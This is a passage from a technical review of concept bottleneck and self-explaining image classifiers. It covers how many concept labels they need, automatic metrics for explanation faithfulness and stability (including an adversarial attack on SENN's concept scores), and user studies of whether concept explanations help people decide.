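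Another way to use fewer labels is to label all the concepts in only some of the images. Semi-supervised training, which the survey by Lee and colleagues mentions, also uses the other images, for instance by having the network reconstruct them. To test whether this helps, one would compare the model with an identical one trained only on the concept-labelled images, both with and without a pretrained backbone. If the benefit appeared only without pretraining, the network would mainly be using the unlabelled images to learn general visual features that a pretrained backbone already has.

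### How many labels it takes to name learned concepts

A network can also learn its variables without concept labels, then use a small labelled set to match them to concepts. In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) calculate how many labelled examples are enough.

They assume that an earlier method has already separated the true concepts. Each learned variable then corresponds to exactly one concept, but the order and scale of the variables are unknown. For example, variable 17 might represent stripes, with larger values meaning fewer stripes.

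Their method predicts each labelled concept from all the variables by linear regression. A penalty called the group lasso pushes the weights of irrelevant variables to zero. The program then pairs concepts with variables so that the total weight of the chosen pairs is as large as possible and no variable is used twice. A sufficient number of labelled examples is

n ≥ 64c²σ²(p + √(8p ln(d/δ)) + 8 ln(d/δ)) / E²

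Here d is the number of concepts and σ is the noise in the labels. The number p is 1 if each concept depends linearly on its variable, and higher for more flexible curves. E is the allowed error in the weights, δ is the allowed probability of failure for the whole set of concepts, and c is a constant that is larger when the variables are more correlated. To pair the concepts correctly, E must be at most half the size of the true weight.

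With p = 1, δ = 0.05, c = 2, σ = 0.1 and E = 0.5, the formula gives about 570 examples for 20 concepts and 770 for 200. Ten times as many concepts require only 35% more examples because the number of concepts, d, appears only inside a logarithm. But every example needs a value for every concept, so the total number of values to collect rises from about 11,000 to about 155,000.

The theorem also requires the variables to be almost uncorrelated, with a correlation limit of about 0.07 in general and 0.02 for c = 2. The correlation between stripes and hooves would exceed this limit in any dataset with many zebras. In simulations, the method still worked well when correlations were higher than the theorem allows.

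Fokkema and colleagues tested the method on artificial time series with ten underlying variables and on rendered images of simple objects with known position, rotation, colour and lighting. The table gives the share of variables that the linear version paired with the wrong concept.

| Data and network that learned the variables | 10 labelled examples | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
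| Time series, DMS-VAE | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Time series, iVAE | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Rendered images, CITRIS-VAE | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Rendered images, iVAE | 45% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the time series, 20 examples were enough for one network, while the other still made a few mistakes with 1,000. Both used the same data and labels, so the difference comes from how well each network's earlier training had separated the variables.

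A concept score can be inaccurate even when the pairing is correct. With 10,000 labelled rendered images, the linear version paired every CITRIS-VAE variable correctly, but its average R² was only 0.44, where 1 means perfect prediction of the concept's value. A small neural network reached 0.65 but required about 100 times as much computation.

These numbers also leave out the data needed to learn the variables. For photographs such as those in AwA2, no amount of unlabelled data is guaranteed to separate stripes from hooves, and a variable that mixes them has no single correct name. Repeating the experiment on photographs with labels for each image, such as those in CUB, would show how much of the saving remains when the variables are only partly separated.

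### Replacing labels with rules

*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero et al., 2025) introduces the Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner (H-CMR), which reduces the need for concept labels by using knowledge that a person writes down. H-CMR predicts some concepts directly from the image and derives the others with logical rules, such as "concept 3 is present if concept 1 is present and concept 2 is absent". It normally learns these rules from data, but a person can also add rules or fix them before training.

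The test with fewer labels used pairs of handwritten digits, with the digits and their sum as concepts. The model was given rules that define 18 of the concepts in terms of 10 others, and had to predict those 10 directly from the images. The test then compared this model with an otherwise identical one that had to learn its own rules, as concept labels were removed from the training set.

If the model recognises the basic concepts correctly, the rules determine the derived ones. The rules also allow a label for a derived concept to help train the basic ones. For example, if two digits have a labelled sum of 0, both must be 0, even if neither digit is labelled. A sum of 9 is less informative because ten pairs of digits produce it, but it still rules out the other 90 pairs.

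Debot and colleagues report that the model with these human rules remained highly accurate when only part of the concept labels remained, and that the rules made training more data-efficient. This comparison isolates the cause better than most of the others because both versions use the same architecture and learn directly from the images, without a pretrained backbone. The gain therefore comes from the rules rather than from self-supervision or pretraining.

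Arithmetic suits this approach unusually well because its rules have no exceptions. The researchers also trained H-CMR on CIFAR-10 and CUB, but they tested it with fewer labels only on the digits. A rule for photographs, such as "a zebra has stripes and hooves", fails whenever grass hides the hooves. Repeating the test on CUB with labels for individual photographs would show whether imperfect rules still reduce the number of labels needed, or whether they cause the model to predict bird parts that are not visible in the photograph.

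## Automatic tests of explanation quality

A classifier's accuracy does not measure how well its explanations describe what it did, so researchers also score the explanations, often automatically. Most of these scores measure whether the classifier relies on a concept, and few measure whether the concept matches its name. The names of the scores are also confusing, because papers use "faithfulness" and "fidelity" for several different things.

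### SENN's faithfulness test

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested whether concepts with high relevance weights matter to the prediction. For a given image, their program sets each concept's weight to zero in turn and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. It then calculates the correlation between the original weights and these drops.

Here is the test on the zebra photograph, removing each concept from both class scores.

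| Concept removed | Zebra weight | Probability of zebra | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.91 | |
| Stripes | 2.0 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Water | −1.0 | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| Hooves | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.00 |

The correlation is 0.88. It is below 1 partly because hooves have a positive weight for zebra but support horse equally, so removing them changes nothing. The test also ignores the concept scores. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a blog post about a replication by Aman Hussain and three other students, points out that a positive weight lowers the class score when the concept score is negative. It would be better to correlate the product of weight and concept score.

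Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran the test on tabular data, where SENN used the raw measurements as its concepts, and on handwritten digits, where it learned its concepts. They report that SENN did better than two post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, on the tabular data. Removing a concept is a cleaner test than blacking out part of an image, because the altered image is unlike anything in the network's training data.

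However, the linear decision layer largely guarantees a high correlation, because the class score is a sum and removing a concept subtracts exactly that concept's contribution. The correlation would still be 0.88 if the "stripes" score actually measured dry grass.

### Stability, and an attack that it misses

SENN's second test looks for the worst case among images close to the original image x:

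L̂(x) = max ‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, over all images x′ within a distance ε of x

A low value means the relevance weights θ change little compared with the concept scores h. For explanations of raw inputs, the change in the input replaces the change in h.

SENN was consistently and substantially more stable than the post-hoc methods. The search for unstable cases was also more thorough for SENN because it could follow SENN's gradients, whereas it was limited to 40 attempts per case for LIME and 200 for the other methods. The post-hoc methods may therefore be less stable than they appeared, because the weaker search could have missed some of their unstable cases.

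Making explanations more stable reduced accuracy somewhat. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.11% without the robustness penalty to 98.7% with the strongest one. The students matched SENN's accuracy on digits and on a dataset of criminal risk scores, but found a significantly larger drop in accuracy from the penalty. They also had difficulty finding any example whose explanation made sense.

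Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked SENN's concept scores, which the stability score leaves out. They trained a SENN with 12 concepts on handwritten digits, then searched for small changes to an image that kept the predicted digit but moved the concept scores towards those of another digit. In one case the network still recognised an altered 9 as a 9, although the image's concept scores were now close to those of a 2. Across the test set, the concept scores of altered images were closer to those of another digit than the scores of unaltered images were to those of their nearest neighbour of the same digit.

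The weights hardly changed in this attack, so SENN would still get a good stability score. The score is the change in the weights divided by the change in the concept scores, and lower is better. If the weights change by 0.1 and the concept scores by 0.5, the ratio is 0.2. If the concept scores change by 5 instead, the ratio improves to 0.02, although the explanation has changed far more. The attack also suggests that SENN stores much of its class information in the weights, since a 9 could keep its label with concept scores like those of a 2.

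A classifier with fixed weights always has a perfect stability score of zero, because its weights never change, even when its explanations do. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash attacked one such model, PrototypeDL, which explains a digit by its distance to learned example digits. Before the attack, an image of a 2 was 0.23 away from its nearest example, also a 2. Afterward, its nearest example was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, but the model still classified the image as a 2. A stability test for these models has to measure how much the concept scores change, and they propose adding this to SENN's requirements.

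### Accuracy through the concepts alone

In their 2022 paper, Sarkar and colleagues define "faithfulness" as the share of test images that a model classifies correctly from its concept scores. For SENN and CBM, this is the same as their accuracy.

Leakage raises this score. In the donkey example, the score would be 100% even though neither animal has stripes, and correcting the stripes scores to zero would reduce it to 50%. The measure shows that the concept scores contain enough information to predict the class, but it cannot show that the explanation is true.

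Sarkar and colleagues also used it to compare their model with post-hoc methods. They modified each image according to its explanation and passed it through the network again. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 34.23% with LIME and 76.91% with Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps, compared with 90.86% through the concepts. The comparison favours the concept model because its concept branch was trained for this task, whereas classifiers are not normally trained on images altered in this way.

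### What 99% fidelity leaves open

Sarkar and colleagues use "fidelity" for how often the 2022 model's two predictions agree, which was 99.11% on CIFAR-10 and 97.84% on AwA2 without concept labels. For SENN and CBM it would be 100% by construction, because their only prediction comes from the concepts. Sinha and colleagues use "concept fidelity" for the consistency of concepts between images of the same class, which is an unrelated measure.

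On CIFAR-10, the two branches disagreed on 89 of the 10,000 test images. The main branch classified 82 more images correctly than the concept branch, so it must have been right in at least 82 of those 89 cases. A disagreement therefore usually means that the explanation supports a wrong class, and rarely that the main prediction is wrong.

The two branches agree on the other 9,911 images, but they can give the same answer for different reasons. If the main branch recognises zebras by dry grass and the concept branch recognises them by stripes, they will agree as long as the zebras in the test set stand on dry grass. Photographs of zebras in other settings could reveal the difference, but a test set drawn from the same source as the training images contains few of them.

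Users also can't correct the main prediction by changing the concept scores. If someone changes the water score from 0.9 to 0.1, only the concept branch's prediction can change.

Concept labels reduced fidelity slightly, to 97.19% on AwA2 and from 97.52% to 95.87% on CUB. This may be because concept scores that also have to fit attributes cannot match the main branch's class scores as closely.

### Distance from the AwA2 attributes

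Explanation error is the distance between a model's concept scores and the listed attributes, so lower is better. On AwA2, the error was 0.89 for the 2022 model with concept labels and 0.97 without them, compared with 0.91 for CBM and 0.99 for SENN.

The comparison makes sense for the two models trained on attribute labels because each concept has a fixed attribute to match. The other two models learn their concepts in an arbitrary order, and Sarkar and colleagues do not describe a step that pairs these concepts with attributes. Without one, a perfect set of concepts can score badly. Suppose an image has stripes and hooves but no water, so the true values for stripes, water and hooves are (1, 0, 1). A model that detects all three correctly but outputs water first gives (0, 1, 1), which is a distance of 1.41 from the true values, while a model that outputs 0.5 for every concept has a distance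 of only 0.87.

The gap between 0.97 and 0.99 is therefore not evidence that the 2022 model discovers attributes better than SENN. The scale of the scores also matters, because a concept's scores can rank all images correctly by stripes and still be far from 0 and 1.

### Switching off the strongest concepts

Sarkar and colleagues tested whether the classifier uses its concepts by rescaling the concept scores to between 0 and 1, setting those above a threshold to zero, and predicting the class from the rest. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 43.19% for the 2022 model without labels and to 66.57% for SENN. They treat lower accuracy as better because it means the removed concepts were essential.

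The models start from different accuracies, so the fall is more informative than the final figure.

| AwA2 | Accuracy through concepts | Explanation error | Accuracy after zeroing | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENN | 76.41% | 0.99 | 61.39% | 15.0 |
| 2022 model, no labels | 79.29% | 0.97 | 37.61% | 41.7 |
| CBM | 81.61% | 0.91 | 40.29% | 41.3 |
| 2022 model, with labels | 83.30% | 0.89 | 35.92% | 47.4 |

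CBM beats the unlabelled 2022 model on two explanation measures, accuracy and explanation error, although Sarkar and colleagues write that their method outperforms the baselines on all of them. CBM does worse after zeroing, but most of that difference disappears when one compares how far each model's score falls. On CUB, even the labelled version is less accurate through its concepts than CBM, at 62.59% against 64.17%.

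The fall shows how much the concept-based prediction relies on the strongest concepts, but not what those concepts mean. Removing a concept for dry grass would be just as damaging to a classifier that recognises zebras by dry grass. The group switch-off test in the 2021 preprint has the same limitation. A concept that copies a class score would do especially well on these tests, because removing it would remove that score.

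A small fall doesn't prove that a model ignores its concepts either. SENN may spread the same evidence over several concepts, so the remaining ones are enough. The result also depends on the threshold, because a model with many high scores loses more concepts. *CBM-Bench* avoids choosing a threshold. It ranks the concepts by their effect on the correct class, then removes them one by one and records accuracy along the way. It also does the reverse, starting with no concepts and restoring the most important ones first.

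### Matching concepts to human categories

LCBM's concepts have no names, so De Santis and colleagues first paired them with human categories. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the best total agreement. This is the step that the explanation error lacks. They then calculated the F1 score for each pair:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is, among images in which a concept is active, the share that belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category's images in which the concept is active. Using both prevents a concept from scoring well just by being active in every image, which gives it a recall of 1 for any category but low precision. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compares 18 such metrics from 19 earlier studies, including recall and F1, within one framework and applies sanity checks to them.

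On CIFAR-100, Label-free CBM scored 0.45, about the same as SENN's 0.44 and well below LCBM's 0.60. The categories were the dataset's 20 equal-sized groups, such as "large carnivores", which lowers the scores of concepts for features shared across groups. A concept that detects large carnivores perfectly would score 1, but one that detects fur perfectly would have an F1 score of only 0.40 if furry animals made up exactly four of the groups. The algorithm can pair the fur concept with only one of those groups, so its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.25.

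The second concept, "large carnivore", is less useful in an explanation because it narrows down the answer "tiger" but doesn't describe what in the picture looks like a tiger. A network can also get a perfect score by recognising the 100 classes and sorting them into their groups, without detecting any feature that different groups share. LCBM's score of 0.60 shows that its concepts follow these groups more closely than its rivals' concepts do, but doesn't show that they agree better with human concepts in general.

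The result for adding two handwritten digits is stronger evidence because a concept that detects a 9 does not restate the class. The class is the sum, and the human categories are the individual digits. LCBM scored 0.81, SENN 0.58 and Label-free CBM 0.50. On CUB, where the categories were 112 bird attributes, LCBM scored 0.55, SENN 0.41 and Label-free CBM 0.45.

It is unclear what F1 score would count as bad, because De Santis and colleagues report a "macro" F1, which may average only over concepts or may also average the scores for detecting presence and absence. In the latter case, a concept that is never active would score 0.49 on CIFAR-100, because predicting absence is correct for 95% of images. All the methods compared with LCBM would then score lower than a concept that is never active.

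### Where LCBM's measures disagree

De Santis and colleagues also calculated the Concept Alignment Score (CAS). It groups images by the model's internal representation of a concept and measures whether images with the same human label fall into the same groups. For LCBM, this representation is the concept's embedding. The table compares the two scores with class accuracy. ProtoPNet compares parts of an image with learned image patches.

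| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Class accuracy | F1 | CAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCBM | 57.92% | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| ProtoPNet | 50.81% | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| SENN | 43.46% | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Label-free CBM | 38.76% | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| BotCL, contrastive | 33.72% | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| BotCL, reconstruction | 7.53% | 0.38 | 0.09 |

LCBM ranks first on every measure, but the order of the other models changes from one measure to the next. Label-free CBM is second on F1 but last on CAS, and ProtoPNet is second on accuracy but last on F1. BotCL with reconstruction classifies only 7.53% of images correctly, yet its F1 score is almost as high as the contrastive version's, which suggests that even a poor set of concepts gets an F1 score close to 0.38.

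F1 is the more relevant measure of whether people and the model group images in the same way, because it uses the concept scores that appear in the explanation. CAS indicates how much of a human category one could recover from the whole representation, so a high CAS may reflect information in LCBM's embeddings that a user never sees. Accuracy does not measure either of these properties.

Reconstruction error measures how much information about an image its concepts retain. It is the squared difference between the image and the version decoded from its concepts. On CIFAR-100, the error was 0.55 for LCBM and 0.74 for SENN. On CUB, both had an error of 0.05, although LCBM was 16 points more accurate at identifying the bird, so good reconstruction and good classification need different information.

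The other is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the concepts C reduces uncertainty about the class Y:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

With ten equally common classes, H(Y) is 3.32 bits, and I(C; Y) reaches that value when the concepts completely determine the class. De Santis and colleagues tracked I(C; Y) and the mutual information between the concepts and the image during training. Most of the other models lost information about the image while gaining information about the class, but LCBM gained both. This supports their claim that embeddings store more information, but not a claim about meaning. Replacing stripes and hooves with their sum and difference leaves the mutual information unchanged, and leakage also increases I(C; Y).

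The last test turns active concepts off and inactive ones on at random, with a given probability. Accuracy should fall as that probability rises. LCBM had one of the largest drops on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which suggests that its predictions depend on its concepts. This is worth checking in a model with embeddings, because the predictions of supervised models of that kind often change little when their concepts are switched. But any variable that a classifier uses would pass the test, whatever it represents. Turning a concept on also replaces its embedding with a standard one, so part of the drop may come from giving the classifier unusual combinations of inputs.

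### Controls with meaningless concepts

Computing a score for meaningless concepts can show whether the score depends on meaning. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that add a concept layer to an already trained network. Random concepts reached competitive accuracy in its tests, which included CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB.

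They also proved that random concepts can be surprisingly few. The earlier theorem about random concepts required as many of them as there are features for zero error. But suppose the 512 features of ResNet-18 vary in only 50 independent directions, so that every feature vector is a = Uz, where z has 50 entries. A random matrix P with 50 rows turns it into the concept scores c = PUz. The 50 × 50 matrix PU is almost certainly invertible, so z = (PU)⁻¹c, and the original class scores are

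Wa = WU(PU)⁻¹c

where W is the original last layer. The product WU(PU)⁻¹ is a fixed table of weights, so a linear decision layer over 50 meaningless concepts reproduces the network exactly. Real features only approximately follow this pattern, but the result shows that a short concept list is no guarantee of meaning.

Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore define faithfulness without reference to classes. A concept encoder is faithful if its scores match the true concepts as closely as possible on the images the classifier will be used on. The true concepts are usually unknown, so they propose indirect measures for two causes of failure.

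The first cause is learning concepts from one collection of images and looking for them in another, such as learning stripes from photographs of fabric and then looking for them on zebras. To test for this, a second classifier is trained to tell the two collections apart. If it cannot, a theorem limits how much worse the concept encoder can perform on the new images. If it can do so easily, the limit is too loose to be useful, but the encoder may still work, so the test is better at ruling out this cause than at confirming it.

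The second cause is mistakes in labels from a vision-language model such as CLIP. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many images, but consistent ones do not. If CLIP adds the label "clouds" to every image it labels "sky", the encoder learns a single concept with two names. The tests measure both the size of the label error and how systematic it is. On datasets including Elements, a synthetic collection with known concepts, these measures identified failures that accuracy did not reveal.

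A related control replaces the concept names with random words and retrains the model. Antonio De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) applied it to CUB in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. They count how many concepts are needed to cover 95% of the absolute contributions to a class score. In the zebra example, the contributions of 1.80, 0.35 and 0.20 add up to 2.35. Stripes and hooves cover only 91% of this, so the count is three.

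Srivastava and colleagues used VLG-CBM to try to show that accuracy with few concepts is a sign that the concepts are meaningful. With a concept count of about 1.5, the model came close to the original network's accuracy, but it did so with random words too. This happened because VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain classes and looks for it only in training images of those classes, so a concept label nearly identifies the class. When Antonio De Santis and colleagues looked for every concept in all the images, accuracy dropped, and real concepts did slightly better than random words when the count was low. A short explanation is therefore good evidence of meaningful concepts only if the labels don't reveal the class.

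M-CBM extracts concepts from a trained network and has the language model GPT-4.1 name and label them. In the paper that introduced it, M-CBM reached 73.70% accuracy on CUB with a concept count of five, compared with 69.12% for the corrected VLG-CBM. Real concepts clearly beat random words at counts of three to five, but the two performed similarly from about ten upwards.

The paper also tests how well each model predicts its own concepts on test images, using the area under the ROC curve, for which guessing gives 50%. The average was 90.04% for M-CBM and 62.03% for the corrected VLG-CBM. The labels came from other AI models, so a high value shows that the concepts are learnable and consistent but doesn't show that they are correct. The paper concludes that the field still has no systematic way to check whether a model has learned a concept as intended or through a spurious cue.

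### Changing or locating the evidence in the image

A concept called "saw blade" should score lower when the blade is removed from the image. Schrodi and colleagues tested this on UCBM with a photograph of a chainsaw, and the image's similarity to the corresponding concept fell significantly. When they removed the head and neck of an ostrich, the two concepts for those parts were no longer among the five most similar to the image. These results are directly relevant to what the concepts mean, but two photographs are only an illustration. A fuller test would use many images and also remove unrelated parts of the same size.

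*CBM-Bench*, from November 2026, includes SUB, a larger test of this kind for models trained on CUB. It uses synthetic images of birds with one attribute changed, such as a red belly instead of a yellow one. One score measures whether the model detects the new attribute, and another whether it stops reporting the old one. A model that infers belly colour from the species tends to fail, because the rest of the bird still looks like that species.

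Another of its tests, the Energy Pointing Game, measures how much of the evidence for a concept lies inside the region that people marked for it. A heat map gives each pixel a value for its influence on the concept score, and the test divides the sum of the positive values inside the region by the sum of all positive values. If these sums are 8 and 10 for "yellow belly", the result is 0.8. However, the heat map is itself a post-hoc explanation, so a low result could come from a flaw in the map rather than in the concept.

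Concepts without labels have no marked region to compare with, so *CBM-Bench* checks whether a concept's heat maps highlight similar-looking regions in different images, using DINOv2 to measure similarity. This can expose a concept that responds to beaks in one image and branches in another, but not a "stripes" concept that always responds to dry grass, because patches of dry grass look alike.

Models with labelled concepts often had high accuracy but did poorly on these tests. The evidence for their concepts was consistently in the wrong places or looked different from image to image. Among models that discover concepts, those based on sparse autoencoders had more coherent concepts with fewer mixed meanings.

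Synthetic data can help find the cause of such failures. *Measuring What Matters* lets researchers generate labelled datasets and vary the choice of concepts or the quality of the annotations. If a model still fails with perfect labels, the problem is probably its architecture, whereas failing only with poor labels suggests a problem with the data.

Automatically assigned concept names need a separate check. Discover-then-Name CBM finds concepts in CLIP's features with a sparse autoencoder and gives each one the name whose CLIP text vector is closest. *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, a replication study, reproduced the core ideas, but not to the extent the original paper reported. Many active concepts did not seem to match their names.

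## Studies with human participants

Automatic tests can show that a classifier relies on a concept, but not that people can recognise or use the concept. Researchers study recognition with three tasks. In an *intruder* task, participants might see four striped animals and a brown horse, and pick the image that doesn't belong. In a *completion* task, they choose another image that fits with the striped animals. In a *naming* task, they describe what the images have in common in a word or two. In other tasks, participants predict which class the classifier will choose, judge whether its prediction is right, or classify images themselves with its help.

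### Recognising the concepts of LCBM and BotCL

De Santis and colleagues used the three recognition tasks to compare LCBM with BotCL. Their 72 participants were mostly men, many of them in their twenties, and varied in expertise. Each person answered 18 questions, half about LCBM and half about BotCL. The images came from concept dictionaries, which show the seven training images that activate each concept most. The paper includes dictionaries for datasets including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and handwritten digits.

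Each intruder question showed five images, so a random pick would be right 20% of the time. Each completion question showed four images of one concept and several candidates, with the wrong candidates drawn from other concepts in the same dictionary. Participants who couldn't decide could answer "None", which counted as a mistake. In the naming task, they typed one or two words, or "no pattern". A language model then turned the names into vectors, so that "truck" and "lorry" would count as near agreement.

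LCBM did better than BotCL on all three tasks. With LCBM's concepts, participants found the intruder up to 25 percentage points more often and chose the right completing image up to 64 points more often. The names they gave each concept were also more alike, with vector similarity up to 0.35 higher.

A gap of 64 points is hard to attribute to chance, but it may be based on very few concepts. If the questions were split evenly and everyone answered the same ones, each task covered only three concepts per model. De Santis and colleagues do not say how they chose these concepts or which version of BotCL they used. The version trained with reconstruction classified so few CIFAR-100 images correctly that it would have been easy to beat. A concept for birds' feet would also look like an arbitrary collection of birds if participants did not see BotCL's attention maps.

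The naming score may also be flawed, because two people who both type "no pattern" give identical answers, and De Santis and colleagues do not say whether they excluded such answers.

Wang and colleagues had earlier run their own study of BotCL on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants saw images with a concept's attention map and picked phrases from a fixed list to describe the highlighted regions, or answered "None of them". Twenty participants assessed each concept for handwritten digits, and 30 assessed each concept for the bird photographs of CUB. For comparison, the researchers marked regions by hand and scribbled on the images at random.

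| | Answers other than "None of them" | Pairs of answers that matched exactly | Overlap between concepts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, marked by hand | 100.0% | 83.8% | 0.071 |
| Digits, BotCL | 82.5% | 58.1% | 0.199 |
| Digits, random scribbles | 12.2% | 16.3% | 0.438 |
| CUB, marked by hand | 94.9% | 59.5% | 0.512 |
| CUB, BotCL | 87.4% | 53.0% | 0.549 |
| CUB, random scribbles | 21.2% | 19.8% | 0.574 |

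The random scribbles give a baseline score for meaningless regions, which a comparison between two models lacks. On CUB, BotCL came close to the hand-marked regions on the first two measures. The overlap measure compares the answers people gave for different concepts. On CUB, careful marking and scribbling score almost the same on this measure, so BotCL's score is weak evidence that its bird concepts differ from one another.

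The attention map also helps participants a lot. If it highlights the head in every photograph, people will agree on "head", regardless of what the concept score depends on.

### What a coherent set of images can hide

The images that activate a concept most are not typical of it. With LCBM's prior of 0.2, a CIFAR-10 concept would be active in about 9,000 of the 45,000 training images, and the dictionary shows seven of these, fewer than one in a thousand. All seven might show horses while many of the other 8,993 show deer or brown dogs. When an ordinary photograph is explained, its score for the concept will usually be like the scores of these other, more varied images. A fairer test would draw its images at random from all those in which the concept is active.

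A set of images can also look coherent simply because they all belong to one class. LCBM has concepts for horses and for trucks, and anyone can spot a truck among four horses. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with a harder intruder task, in which 73 participants had to find an image from a different concept but the same class. For example, they might have to pick out a close-up of a zebra's hooves from four close-ups of zebra stripes.

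*ConEx* (2026) applies the same control to matching. Its 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five candidate concepts of the same class. The researchers also compared the names people gave to different concepts, whereas De Santis and colleagues measured only the agreement within each concept. If everyone calls every concept "animal", the names agree perfectly but don't distinguish the concepts.

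A correct answer may not reveal which concept a participant had in mind. In one sample question from the LCBM study, the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. Someone who thought the concept was "mammals" and someone who thought it was "light fur" would both answer correctly.

### From recognising concepts to predicting answers

To test whether an explanation conveys how a classifier behaves, researchers can ask people to predict the classifier's answers. Naming concepts doesn't test this, because someone who names a concept "stripes" still doesn't know whether it counts for or against "zebra", or by how much. *VisionLogic* (2025), which discovers visual concepts in trained networks, uses the prediction task with 161 online participants in an experiment on wolves and 190 in one on red foxes. Separate groups received different explanations or served as controls.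 *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* includes both kinds of test for text classifiers, with 42 people finding intruders and rating concepts, and 24 predicting the model's output.

What participants are shown matters in such tests. *HIVE* (2021) is a framework for testing visual explanations, including heat maps and prototypes. Its 19 studies had 950 participants in total. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for sorting the prototypes by class and hiding how strongly each one was activated, although the classifiers use those values. The recognition tests of LCBM and BotCL left out even more, because participants saw no relevance weights.

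Schrodi and colleagues added a user study of UCBM in the published version of their paper, *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2025); the 2024 preprint had none. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), Bogani, Debole and colleagues list this study and the replication of Discover-then-Name CBM among those in which people found concept explanations easy to interpret. They point out that most such studies do not measure whether people make better decisions.

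### Two sparrows and six concepts

Bogani and colleagues measured this in two experiments with 705 participants. Their study is the strongest on the question so far, although its classifiers learned from labelled concepts. In one experiment, 342 people classified photographs as showing a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. The classifier had a frozen CLIP backbone, six concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat", and a linear decision layer. In the other, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones, and the classifier used concepts such as "time pressure".

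Each participant classified ten items without feedback and had one of four levels of help. The first group had no help, the second saw the classifier's prediction, and the third also saw which concepts it had detected. The fourth could switch these concepts on or off and see whether the prediction changed. The classifier was right on eight of the ten items.

| Help | Emails | Sparrows, all images | Sparrows, classifier right |
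|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Prediction | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Prediction and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

On the sparrows, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, while the group that saw only the prediction did not. But a direct comparison between showing concepts and showing only the prediction found no significant difference in either experiment. The classifier alone would have scored 80%, only slightly less than people did with its help.

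The results for wrong predictions are mixed. On emails that the classifier got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the prediction, a barely significant difference. On misclassified sparrows, no difference between the groups was significant. Judging from the averages, people without help were right on about 69% of these images, and people with fixed concepts on about half. These estimates are rough because each participant saw two such images, but they give no sign that seeing the concepts helped people notice the classifier's mistakes.

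Mistaken concepts may also lead people to reject correct predictions. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, each additional concept error was associated with 28% lower odds of accepting a correct prediction among people who could not adjust the concepts. This estimate was very uncertain. There was almost no association among people who could adjust them.

In the sparrow experiment, participants used the switches to change 33% of the wrongly detected concepts but only 5% of the correct ones. They were right on 88% of the images where they changed something and on 79% of the others. About a third of the group never changed anything. Without these people, the group's accuracy rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the prediction alone.

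That comparison is no longer fair, because it removes the less engaged people from only one group. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole gain, since the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement for emails. But the odds of a correct answer rose for emails too, from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of people without help. Greater engagement could therefore account for much of the gain on sparrows.

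### Doubting and correcting the classifier

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with dermatological expertise to diagnose ten skin images each. The classifier was right on 70% of the images. The experts agreed with its original prediction 82% of the time when they left its concepts unchanged and 66% of the time when they changed them. Furby and colleagues conclude that changing concepts helped the experts trust the classifier to the right degree. But an expert who already doubts a diagnosis is more likely to change concepts, so the changes may not have caused the lower agreement. Experts who changed concepts were hardly more accurate (78.6%) than those who didn't (78.0%).

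In a second experiment, 104 people played blackjack with a classifier that suggested moves. Those who saw its concepts made better moves than those who saw only its suggestions, by 6.4 points with an accurate classifier and 3.3 points with a less accurate one. Being able to change the concepts did not significantly improve their moves further.

These experiments also cast doubt on a common automatic test, which replaces a model's concept values with the true ones. Koh and colleagues had improved a model's predictions this way. When Furby's participants made the changes, the concepts usually became more accurate, but the class predictions mostly did not. People often changed concepts that had little influence on the answer. The interface may have added to the problem, because participants set yes-or-no concepts with a continuous slider, a design that Bogani and colleagues criticise. The last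 step of Furby's classifiers was a small neural network, so an expert had no fixed weights to consult.

Furby and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the relation between concepts and classes had changed after training, and participants chose which concepts to remove from the classifier. Their choices worked better than random removal and almost as well as retraining. Furby and colleagues also describe a study in which people who labelled images with a model's help often agreed with it whether it was right or wrong.

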